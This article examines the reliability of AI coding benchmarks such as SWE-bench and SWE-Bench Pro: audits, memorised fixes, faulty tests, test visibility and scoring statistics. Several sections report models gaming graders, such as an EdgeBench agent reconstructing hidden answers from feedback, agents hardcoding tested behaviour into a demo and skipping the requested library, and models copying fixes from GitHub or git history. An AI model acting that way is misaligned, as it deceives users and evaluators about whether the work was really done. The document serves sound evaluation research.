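The February audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. The projects in SWE-bench are public, so their code, issues and fixes can easily end up in training data.

OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. One of these, another Django task, has tests that require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", meaning Django versions. The model had evidently learned about the parameter from material published after the fix.

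To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the task description, the developers' fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different approaches. A second model judged how much each answer revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5's own prompts had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced both the fix and description details for one task when the prompt contained only the task's identifier.

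The questioning shows that the models had stored some of the fixes, but not how often they rely on them when solving a task normally, since GPT-5 was trying hard to extract them. The edit_only case is better evidence of such reliance, but it is only one case.

Memorisation and overly strict tests make each other worse. Suppose two models can both solve the problem in the issue, but only one has seen the developers' fix. Both would pass a sound test, but if the test requires a name the issue doesn't state, the model that remembers the name has a clear advantage. Aggarwal and Hu note that a model can also guess such a detail or infer it from the surrounding code, so passing doesn't prove memorisation. Wu and colleagues distinguish memorisation from overfitting to tests because a memorised fix may be correct code, even though it is poor evidence that the model could have worked it out.

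OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation and no model it tried could reproduce a complete fix. Ganhotra notes that two months later, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 included a footnote about evidence of memorisation next to the SWE-Bench Pro score.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 repositories. The tasks are longer, and each comes with a human-written problem statement, list of requirements and interface description. This extra text should have solved the problem of unstated names, because it can give the names that the tests depend on.

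In eight months, the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then checked the tasks for faults as it had with SWE-bench Verified, but with more help from models. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. Two separate reviews followed. In the first, agents based on OpenAI's Codex inspected each repository and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five software engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own opinions before reading the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

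The engineers and the agents disagreed most over weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The estimate of about 30% lies between the two reviews' totals, and it too may be low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The estimate also implies that the best models were passing some of the broken tasks, since fewer than 80% of the tasks were sound.

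OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it. A company that sells models has an interest in blaming the tests its models fail. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders could not check them.

But a later audit supports the estimate. Dan and colleagues, one of whom had helped create SWE-Bench Pro, went through all 731 tasks with the help of models and 23 software engineers. The engineers spent 404 hours deciding which reported faults were real. The team repaired 391 tasks, dropped 89, and released a second version in October 2026. The table shows the main reason for each change.

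| Main fault | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement never stated | 119 | 22 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions reveal the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

In total, 480 tasks (66%) had to be repaired or removed. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because about half of the 480 tasks are in the first row, and some of the changes to those tasks may never have affected a verdict. The four rows on the instructions and the tests total 212 tasks (29%), which is close to OpenAI's figure, although the categories do not match exactly.

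The first row shows that a verdict can be wrong even if the tests are good. For Go projects, the grading software ran the entire repository's tests and sometimes ran out of memory or time. In other cases, an agent had sensibly updated a sample file that the hidden tests also update. The two edits clashed, so the software could not install the tests and counted the patch as a failure. This happened in 44 runs by two models.

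### Adding to the instructions or loosening the tests

When a test checks for something the instructions don't mention, a benchmark builder can add it to the instructions or stop testing for it. Dan and colleagues added it to the instructions and left the hidden tests unchanged. In the vuls task, for example, they added that the program should remove the ".app" ending. They dropped a task if its test depended on how the developers happened to write their fix, because describing that would have given away the solution.

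A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, checked each repair by writing a solution from the new instructions. A repair was kept only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than rerunning the developers' fix, which passes even if the instructions are incomplete.

No agent had solved the vuls task before its instruction was repaired, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved it afterwards. They report on 27 repaired instructions. Every agent had failed the original versions of 18 of these tasks, and the strongest systems now all solve 15 of them. Once the tasks were sound, however, the best models' scores differed little. Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the remaining 642 tasks (99.4%). Memorisation may account for some of that, because the fixes in the original software projects are older than the models.

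More detailed instructions can also reveal too much, as they did in the 22 tasks in the table's fourth row. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), another benchmark, also had this problem and revised the specifications for 71% of its tasks. Of these revisions, 70% removed hints about the implementation or the tests, and the other 30% made a requirement more precise or added a missing one. Removing hints may well remove a name that a test depends on.

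Aggarwal and Hu tried loosening the tests instead, mainly to find out whether overly strict tests were rejecting correct patches. First they gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests. Each model had to predict whether the tests would pass every reasonable fix by competent developers who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. A task counted as too strict only if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail.

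On 206 tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of those that human reviewers had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. The 206 tasks were mostly clear cases, so its accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 117 tasks (23%) in SWE-bench Verified and 258 (35%) in the original SWE-Bench Pro. On average, the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

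That gap could exist just because the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu retested 2,186 patches from the top 30 entries that had failed the fail-to-pass tests on flagged tasks but had broken nothing else. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests so that they no longer checked behavior the issue didn't specify. Each new version still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the developers' fix and the patches that had passed before. Of the failed patches, 61% passed the rewritten tests.

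Not all of those patches are correct, because loosening any test lets more patches through. As a comparison, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen one requirement in tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed there now passed. Most of these came from five tasks. They examined some of the patches by hand and found that in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test was right to check. Some of the rewritten tests were also too lax. One, for a task from the pylint project, would accept a wrong file path such as /tmp/pylint.

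Loosening a test can let incorrect code pass, while adding to the instructions can give away the solution. The second risk seems easier to control in a benchmark used to train or rank models, because an engineer can read the new instructions and see what they reveal.

### Whether the rankings survive

Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a score without explaining how people checked the benchmark, what hidden requirements its tests contain and how much uncertainty remains. He doesn't call the leaderboards worthless, even though so many tasks are broken.

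In SWE-Milestone, an agent has to complete stages of a project's development, called milestones, each from a written specification. Ding's October 2026 study found that in 25 of 98 milestones, the tests require something the specification does not contain, which he calls a specification-oracle gap. Runs failed 80.6% of the time on milestones with a gap and 48.4% of the time on those without, but accounting for the gaps barely changed the ranking of the models.

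This makes sense if the gaps affect all the models about equally. If a test requires a name that nobody could guess, every model fails it, which lowers all the scores but doesn't change their order. The order changes only if some models handle the gaps better than others, for example because they have memorised the fixes or tend to choose the same names as the developers.

Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that the ranking may well change. If every patch that passed the looser tests counted as correct, each of the top 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 of the 30 would change rank, some by up to ten places. This figure is an upper bound, since some of those patches are wrong. They also cite SWE-ABS, a project that made the tests stricter instead, where all 30 changed rank. A change of rank can also mean little, because a slight correction is enough to swap two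 entries that are only a few tasks apart.

The range of gains gives a rough idea of which differences between entries to believe. Any two entries' gains would differ by at most 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points, so a lead larger than that would remain even if all the newly accepted patches were correct. A lead of one or two points might not, and companies often base announcements on leads of that size.

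## Deciding which tests the model may see

Unstated requirements would do much less harm if models could see the tests. The date widget's test, for example, shows that the widget should return "0-0-0". But a model that can see the tests can also write code that handles only the tested inputs, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the code works on others. So anyone who sets up a coding task has to decide how many tests to show the model, and how much to reveal about the hidden ones after each submission.

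### Levels of access

If the model sees no tests, it has to work from the specification and write its own tests to check the result. SWE-bench hides the developers' new tests from the model in this way. The model can't tailor its code to the hidden tests, but if the specification is incomplete, correct programs will fail them.

Public examples easily settle some ambiguities. In the second-largest problem, the example in which [5, 9] gives 5 shows that the program should return the value, not its position in the list. Examples also give the model tests to run. A model can write code that passes only these few tests, like the program with two stored answers, but it gains little because the grade depends on the hidden tests.

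If the model can read every test, the suite becomes part of the specification. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured part of this effect, using agents that worked through a series of requests on one project. When the grading software left the tests for earlier requests in the repository instead of keeping them out, scores rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The old tests helped the agents avoid breaking earlier features and contained names and conventions that later tests relied on.

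Even good visible tests miss some bugs. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) let two older models see the developers' own tests while revising their patches. Among the patches that passed those tests, 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 223 and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 broke something that other tests in the project check.

An agent working in a repository can usually edit the tests as well as read them. A grader can guard against this by making the test files read-only or by running its own copy instead of the agent's. But the agent can still read the tested inputs and write special cases for them.

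A builder can also show the model only part of the suite. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system that shows 40% to 70% of its tests, including the main case for each rule, and hides variants such as reworded requests and boundary values. In production, any hidden test that fails becomes visible, and the system tries again. This helps fix the fault, but the builder then needs a new hidden test to check whether the fix generalizes.

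### Scores on visible and held-out tests

Researchers can measure how much a model has overfitted to the visible tests by grading the same program on tests the model has never seen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Each task has a specification and, on average, 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query. The specification requires the features to work together, and a reference solution passes both suites.

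Nearly all the agents came close to a full score on the visible tests. Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The gap was larger for weaker models and for larger programs. The largest gaps (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, although the trend is loose. Further rounds of revision did not close the gap.

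Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. Suppose each feature passes its visible tests but works on only 90% of other inputs. If the failures are independent, a hidden test that needs three features would pass about 73% of the time, so ordinary bugs alone could produce a 27-point gap. The gap measures overfitting to tests, and some of that overfitting may involve no attempt to cheat.

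Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, looked at the code itself to see why gains did not carry over. Three models tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. In each round, a model proposed a new version, and the software measured its speed under a few settings and kept the faster version. One other setting was held out until the end. In 53 runs the program became at least 5% faster under the measured settings, but in 16 of these the gain did not carry over to the held-out one.

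Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one of the 16 programs, adding a fast path for when a parameter *d* equals 2, as it did in every measured setting. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original in those settings, but only 0.90 times as fast in the held-out setting, where *d* was 3. Gallego attributes nine of the failures to this kind of tuning, two to code that gave wrong results outside the measured settings, and three to methods that suited only the measured data. In the remaining two cases, nothing was wrong with the code, because the hardware allowed no further speedup.

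Three of the task descriptions had mentioned the held-out setting by mistake, and in four runs the models wrote separate code for it. Gallego removed the mentions and ran those tasks again. The special code disappeared, and in one case the speed in the held-out setting fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times. With one run per condition, the size of that drop may be partly luck, but the experiment shows that a single sentence in the prompt can reveal enough about a held-out test for a model to write code specifically for it.

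### What feedback on hidden tests gives away

A grader can reveal a lot about its tests even while keeping them hidden. Suppose it has nine hidden tests for the second-largest problem and lets the model submit ten programs.

| Feedback after each submission | What ten submissions can reveal |
|---|---|
| One verdict for the whole suite | Ten verdicts, all "fail" until a program passes |
| A verdict for each test | 90 verdicts |
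| A failing input and its right answer | All nine tests |

If a model gets one pass-or-fail verdict for the whole test suite and stops at its first pass, it sees only fails before it stops. It could have written the same ten programs in advance, so the feedback can't steer it towards particular tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses this rule in one of its two conditions. In the other, the model learns only that the system has saved its answer.

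If the model sees a verdict for each hidden test, it can submit programs designed to reveal what the tests contain. If it submits a program that always returns None, the tests that pass are the ones whose right answer is None. It can also submit a program that runs the model's best solution on lists of four or more numbers and returns nonsense for shorter ones, then use the verdicts to infer something about the length of each hidden input.

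If the grader returns a failing input with its right answer, a model can pass the tests without solving the task. Suppose the task is to find the second-largest value in a list, and there are nine tests. The model submits a wrong program, receives the right answer of 1 for [4, 4, 1], stores that answer in its program, and submits again. After nine submissions it has stored all nine answers, and the tenth program passes without any method for finding the second-largest value. The same feedback would also help a model find a bug in a real attempt at the task.

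During the construction of *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), a set of tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours, one agent worked out hidden test answers from the grader's feedback. The task was to predict fluid flow, and the grader returned the absolute error for each hidden case. If a guess of 5 is off by 2, the answer is 3 or 7, and if a guess of 6 is then off by 1, it must be 7. The agent reconstructed the hidden answers in more than 400 submissions and scored a perfect 1.000 with a lookup table, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. ByteDance Seed revised or dropped the affected tasks, made feedback coarser, and limited how many programs an agent could submit and how often.

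Coarser feedback can also reduce the number of correct patches. In the experiment mentioned earlier, where models revised patches to pass machine-generated tests, Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the tests from the models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told only whether its patch had passed, new passes fell from 22 to 14, and the correct patches among them fell from 8 to 6. For GPT-4o, new passes fell from 22 to 16 and correct patches from 9 to 5. Hiding the details thus prevented some false passes but also lost some correct patches, and the counts are too small to tell whether the trade was worthwhile.

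Repeated feedback may also encourage cheating. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where the tests contradict the task, letting models submit several times raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied how agents use a verdict on each test. Two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework. The instructions asked for a reusable library, code that other programs can call. Because a library does nothing visible by itself, the 222 hidden tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use the library.

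In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and passed between 148 and 189 of them. In twelve runs, they could run the suite and see the name and verdict of each test, but not its code. Eleven of the twelve passed 221 or 222 tests. The twelfth never ran the tests and passed 161.

Despite the near-perfect scores, in seven of those eleven runs the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo, leaving the corresponding part of the library unused or missing. In one GPT-5.5 run, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same in a Claude run where the demo used the library properly, 12 of the 29 failed. Another GPT-5.5 run produced no library.

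Some of the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". With that wording, all three Claude runs used the library properly, but both GPT-5.5 runs that executed the tests bypassed the library. This is one task with three runs per agent in each condition, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is, but it does show that hiding the test code is not enough if the tests don't check part of what the user asked for.

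### Why a hidden set wears out

Statisticians faced the same problem before language models could program. An analyst builds a predictor on one part of the data and checks it on another, called the holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the check is fair only if the predictor does not depend on the holdout. An analyst who changes the predictor after seeing its holdout score makes it depend on the holdout.

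Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a simple attack on contests where each entry is a list of yes-or-no answers to hidden questions:

1. Submit many random lists and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that got more than half the answers right.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list did slightly better than chance on the scored questions by luck, and the vote combines these small gains. The final entry therefore scores well on those questions but does no better than a coin toss on new ones.

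Let *n* be the number of hidden questions and *k* the number of submissions. If the participant fixes all the submissions in advance, the largest error in any score is typically around √(log *k* / *n*). If the participant sees each score and uses it to choose later submissions, the error can grow like √(*k* / *n*). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first quantity by 1.4 and the second by 10.

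The reason is that feedback multiplies the programs a participant might end up with. Dwork and colleagues point out that *b* bits of feedback allow at most 2^*b* different histories, and each history can lead to a different final program. The hidden set has to be large enough that probably none of these programs gets a misleading score by luck. For scores between 0 and 1, Gallego gives this margin:

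*r* = √( ((*b* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2*n*) )

With probability at least 1 − β, the true score is no more than *r* below the measured one. For ten submissions with one bit of feedback each, a margin *r* of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 530 hidden tests. If the grader returns three full-precision numbers each time, as Gallego's did, it requires about 67,000. Gallego's loop used three settings, so even one-bit feedback would give a margin of 1.33, which is wider than the whole scale.

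When a grader returns a verdict for each test, every extra test adds one bit to every answer. After ten submissions, *b* is 10*n*, and the margin stays above 1.8 however many tests there are. The score may still be accurate, but the formula no longer guarantees it. The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs that matter, which hand-picked tests are not.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.01, it can announce only about 100 improvements, however many submissions arrive, so the scores reveal little about the hidden set. The error in the best score is then at most of the order of (log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of hidden questions. With 1,000 hidden questions, going from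 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this bound by about 12%. The guarantee weakens if one participant uses many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the hidden set must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts. A company running many agents separately would presumably face the same problem.

Thresholdout, the method Dwork and colleagues propose, compares a candidate's scores on the visible and hidden data. If the scores are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns a score with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with *n*, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than *n*².

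These are worst-case results, and people often overfit much less. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle contest and found little overfitting. The Ladder's ranking was very close to the official one. An agent that submits hundreds of programs against the same hidden cases is more like Blum and Hardt's attack than like those teams' submissions. The simplest protection is to keep a further set of tests and use it once, after the last submission.

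### How hidden tests leak

Limiting feedback is useless if the model can get the tests or the solution some other way, such as from the internet, where many benchmarks publish both. In an EdgeBench task about stock prices, an agent tried to search the web for the data it was supposed to predict, but its container (the isolated environment it worked in) had no network access.

Tests can also leak through the grader. In the *BOBA* run that left old tests in the repository, the software graded each request inside the agent's container. In the later run, it graded a temporary copy, then discarded it. EdgeBench sends submissions to a separate container, and the agent's container never holds the hidden files.

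A third route is the project's history. The version-control program Git stores every saved change, called a commit. If a benchmark builder restores an old version of a project but leaves the later commits in place, the agent can look up the developers' fix. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found this fault in a multilingual version of SWE-bench. After the researchers removed the later commits from 300 tasks, none of the eight models scored higher, and one lost 8.0 percentage points. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found the same fault in the public SWE-Bench Pro containers, where it raised scores by up to 6.9%.

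Removing later commits may not be enough, because an earlier commit can contain the answer if a bug has returned. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the history for a related issue, found an earlier fix and copied it almost line for line, as a human developer would reasonably do. That paper's standard setup deletes the history and starts a new one with a single commit. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) instead forbids commands such as `git log`. If an agent's settings cannot block these commands, any successful run that used them is counted as a failure. Deleting the history seems better, since other Git commands can show the same commits and an agent may look at the history for innocent reasons.

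Training data is the hardest leak to close, because isolation does not help when the information is already in the model. Models have memorised some SWE-bench fixes, and they may have memorised hidden tests too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, asked to list its instructions for a music task, gave four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks but the task never mentions. This suggests memorisation, though music textbooks also give standard ranges for four voices.

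The defence is to use problems newer than the model's training data, which LiveCodeBench's release dates make possible. For their Codeforces comparison, Xie and colleagues chose problems published from March 2026 onwards, because the model that wrote the tests had a stated training cutoff of January. Such a set has to be replaced as newer models come out. A private set lasts longer, but outsiders can't check it for faulty tests.

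### Letting the model run the original program

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) reveals the required behaviour without showing any tests. The agent gets a finished program and its user documentation, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The agent can run the original any number of times but cannot read its code. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, with a median of 770 hidden tests per task.

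If the second-largest problem worked like this, the model could run the original on [4, 4, 1] and see that the answer is 1. It could get the correct output for any input, but it would still have to think of trying a repeated maximum. Running the original doesn't reveal which inputs the grader uses, because the original behaves the same whether or not an input is in the hidden suite. The model can therefore run it thousands of times without making the hidden tests less useful as a check.

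This also makes it easier to write fair tests. Another agent, with access to the source code, wrote the tests by exploring the original program, and each test had to pass on the original and fail on a dummy program. Since the tests check only outward behaviour, the model can find any expected output by running the same command on the original. Yang and colleagues found no tests that used options missing from the documentation. But the method needs a working program to copy, and it treats the original's bugs as correct behaviour.

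When the benchmark came out in May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed all the tests for any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a later set of 50 tasks with the same design, the four leading agents analysed in the original paper spent 23% to 34% of their actions running the program they had to copy.

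Yang and colleagues also gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. Nine judge models checked for signs that an agent had found the original source code or submitted a wrapper around the original program. For three of the four models, a majority of the judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so nobody could reliably remove the affected runs. The standard version of the benchmark therefore blocks internet access completely.

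## Turning test results into a score

A program that passes 95% of its tests, as a few did on ProgramBench, may count as a near success or a failure, depending on how the benchmark turns test results into a task score. Evaluators then combine results across attempts and tasks into one number, and readers have to allow for the effects of faulty tests and luck on that number.

### All the tests or a fraction of them

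Most coding benchmarks give a program one point if it passes every test and nothing otherwise. Others give partial credit, usually the fraction of tests passed. Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if there isn't one. Eight of its ten tests use lists of two or more distinct numbers, and the other two use [4, 4, 1] and [7]. The program `sorted(xs)[-2]` passes only the first eight, so it scores 0 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second. If the benchmark's builder adds 90 more tests like those eight, the program's partial credit rises to 0.98, though the program is no better. A program that always returns None also gets some partial credit, because None is the correct answer for [7].

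Partial credit rewards programs for handling the cases that the test suite covers most often. All-or-nothing scoring rewards only complete programs, which is usually what a user needs, but a single faulty test can fail every correct program. It also can't separate models when none of them solves anything. Chen and colleagues, who used the strict score, note that the APPS paper gave partial credit, measured as the fraction of tests passed, only because so few programs passed every test that the strict score was noisy.

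Some benchmarks mix all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index with three equally weighted parts. In one part, a code change scores 0 if it fails a blocking check and between 70% and 100% otherwise. Another part is all-or-nothing, and the third tests answers to questions about a repository. A gain on such an index may mean that an agent solves more tasks or that it solves the same tasks better.

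### pass@k

Models give different answers on different attempts, so evaluators often sample several programs per problem. Suppose a model writes *n* programs and *c* of them pass. To estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes, imagine drawing *k* of the *n* at random. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Of these choices, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failing programs, so

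pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If 3 of 10 generated programs pass (*n* = 10, *c* = 3), pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For *k* = 5, there are 252 possible sets of five programs, 21 of which contain no passing program, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark's score is the average pass@*k* over all problems.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. If each program passes independently with probability *p*, any particular set of *k* programs has a (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of containing no pass. The fraction C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) is the share of all sets of *k* programs that contain no pass, so its expected value is also (1 − *p*)^*k*. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k* gives only 0.83 in the example. It is equivalent to putting each program back after drawing it, so the same failing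 program can be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues show that this formula's estimates are too low on average.

On HumanEval, Codex had a pass@1 of 28.8% and a pass@100 of 72.3%. To reach 72.3%, a user would have to pick out a passing program from the 100 whenever there was one, which the benchmark can do because it has the hidden tests. For a version of Codex with further training, at least one of 100 programs passed on 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the program with the highest average probability per token solved only 44.5%.

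A large *k* also magnifies the effect of false passes. If every program a model writes for a problem is wrong, but 5% of them pass the tests, its pass@100 on that problem is over 99%.

The opposite measure, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts pass. Its estimator is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports both measures for DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for coding, on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business-management software, reports pass^5 but not pass@k, on the grounds that engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than whether one of many retries succeeds. That seems right for most users, though pass@k is useful where programs can be checked easily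 and reliably.

### Correcting for faulty tests

Let *p* be the share of a model's programs that are really correct. Let *a* be the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, and *b* the share of correct programs that fail them. The observed pass rate *q* is then

*q* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

If *q* = 0.60, *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.05, then *p* = 0.40 / 0.75, or about 0.53. The share of passing programs that are correct is *p*(1 − *b*) / *q*, or about 84%. The other 16% of passing programs are wrong. Papers often call this share a false-positive rate, but using it as *a* in the formula gives the wrong answer, because *a* is the share of wrong programs that pass.

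Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *SALUS* (2026) uses it in an audit of benchmarks for writing database queries. An automated auditor flagged tasks as faulty, and people labelled a random sample of 200 tasks from each benchmark to measure how often the auditor was right. After correction, the estimated share of faulty tasks was about 37% in one benchmark and 27% in another. An evaluator could likewise measure *a* and *b* for a test suite by checking a sample of programs by hand.

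Such estimates are often rough. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) grades repairs to robot software by running the robot in a simulator. Tuzikov found that the grader accepted 2 of 8 wrong patches and rejected 1 of 6 correct ones. He gives fractions because percentages would suggest too much precision. A result of 2 in 8 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 59%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of 2 points in *q* changes *p* by 10 points.

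The correction also has to be made separately for each model, because *a* depends on what kind of wrong programs a model writes. Here are three models that all score 60%, with *b* = 0.05:

| Wrong programs that pass (*a*) | True success rate (*p*) | Passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 97% |
| 20% | 53% | 84% |
| 30% | 46% | 73% |

A model whose wrong programs fail only in rare cases will have a higher *a* than one whose wrong programs crash. A model that has learned to satisfy tests without solving the task will also have a higher *a*. Tuzikov's grader accepted all 11 patches written to hide a fault without repairing it.

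Something similar happens on real leaderboards. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One of those tasks requires a program to convert a database password to text, but the original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Two agents that had tied at 76.8% fell to 61.2% and 63.8% on the new tests. If the new tests classified every patch correctly and the old ones rejected no correct patches, *a* was about 40% for the first agent and 36% for the second.

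Neither assumption is quite true. The new tests may reject some correct patches, and the old ones certainly did. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points under the stronger tests, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would have raised the leading scores by up to 12 points. False passes and false fails may therefore roughly cancel out, so that the total score looks about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

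### What SWE-Bench Pro's top score implies

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, when OpenAI published its audit. Its two reviews judged different numbers of tasks to be broken, and each implies a minimum number of passes on broken tasks:

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Remaining tasks | 531 (72.6%) | 482 (65.9%) |
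| Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | 56 (7.7 points) | 105 (14.4 points) |

The last row assumes that the model solved every one of the remaining tasks. If it failed any of them, even more of its passes came from broken tasks. There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

- Some of the broken tasks had weak tests, which are easy to pass. But even if the model passed every task for which this was the main fault, 3.6 points would remain by the agents' count and 5.0 by the engineers', though some of the other broken tasks may have had weak tests as a second fault.
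- The model may have guessed what the tests wanted. Aggarwal and Hu describe four SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests require an unstated choice, such as a particular order or error message, which nearly all the top agents happened to make.
- It may have memorised the developers' fixes.
- It may have looked them up, if it had internet access. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those passes held up.
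- The reviewers may have called some sound tasks broken. When Dan and colleagues' engineers checked 200 tasks that their own audit had flagged, they rejected the complaint in 45.

OpenAI named neither the model nor the tasks it passed, so outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributed.

### Unstable tests and computing limits

A correct program can also fail because a test is flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the code. When a program has to pass every test, even rare failures add up. If each of 50 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others, about 5% of correct patches will fail. Dan and colleagues dropped 16 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose list of required tests named a whole file, because any flaky failure in that file would make a correct patch fail.

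It is often impossible to tell whether a test is flaky just by reading it. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) found that programs for detecting flaky tests from their code scored well largely because of shortcuts in the data, and argues that flakiness often depends on the environment. A safer check is to run the reference solution many times and remove any test whose verdict changes.

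A grader can also run each submitted program several times, but then it needs a rule for combining the verdicts. A correct program that passes 95% of runs will pass three out of three only 86% of the time, but at least two out of three 99% of the time. Requiring only two passes also lets through more programs with occasional bugs.

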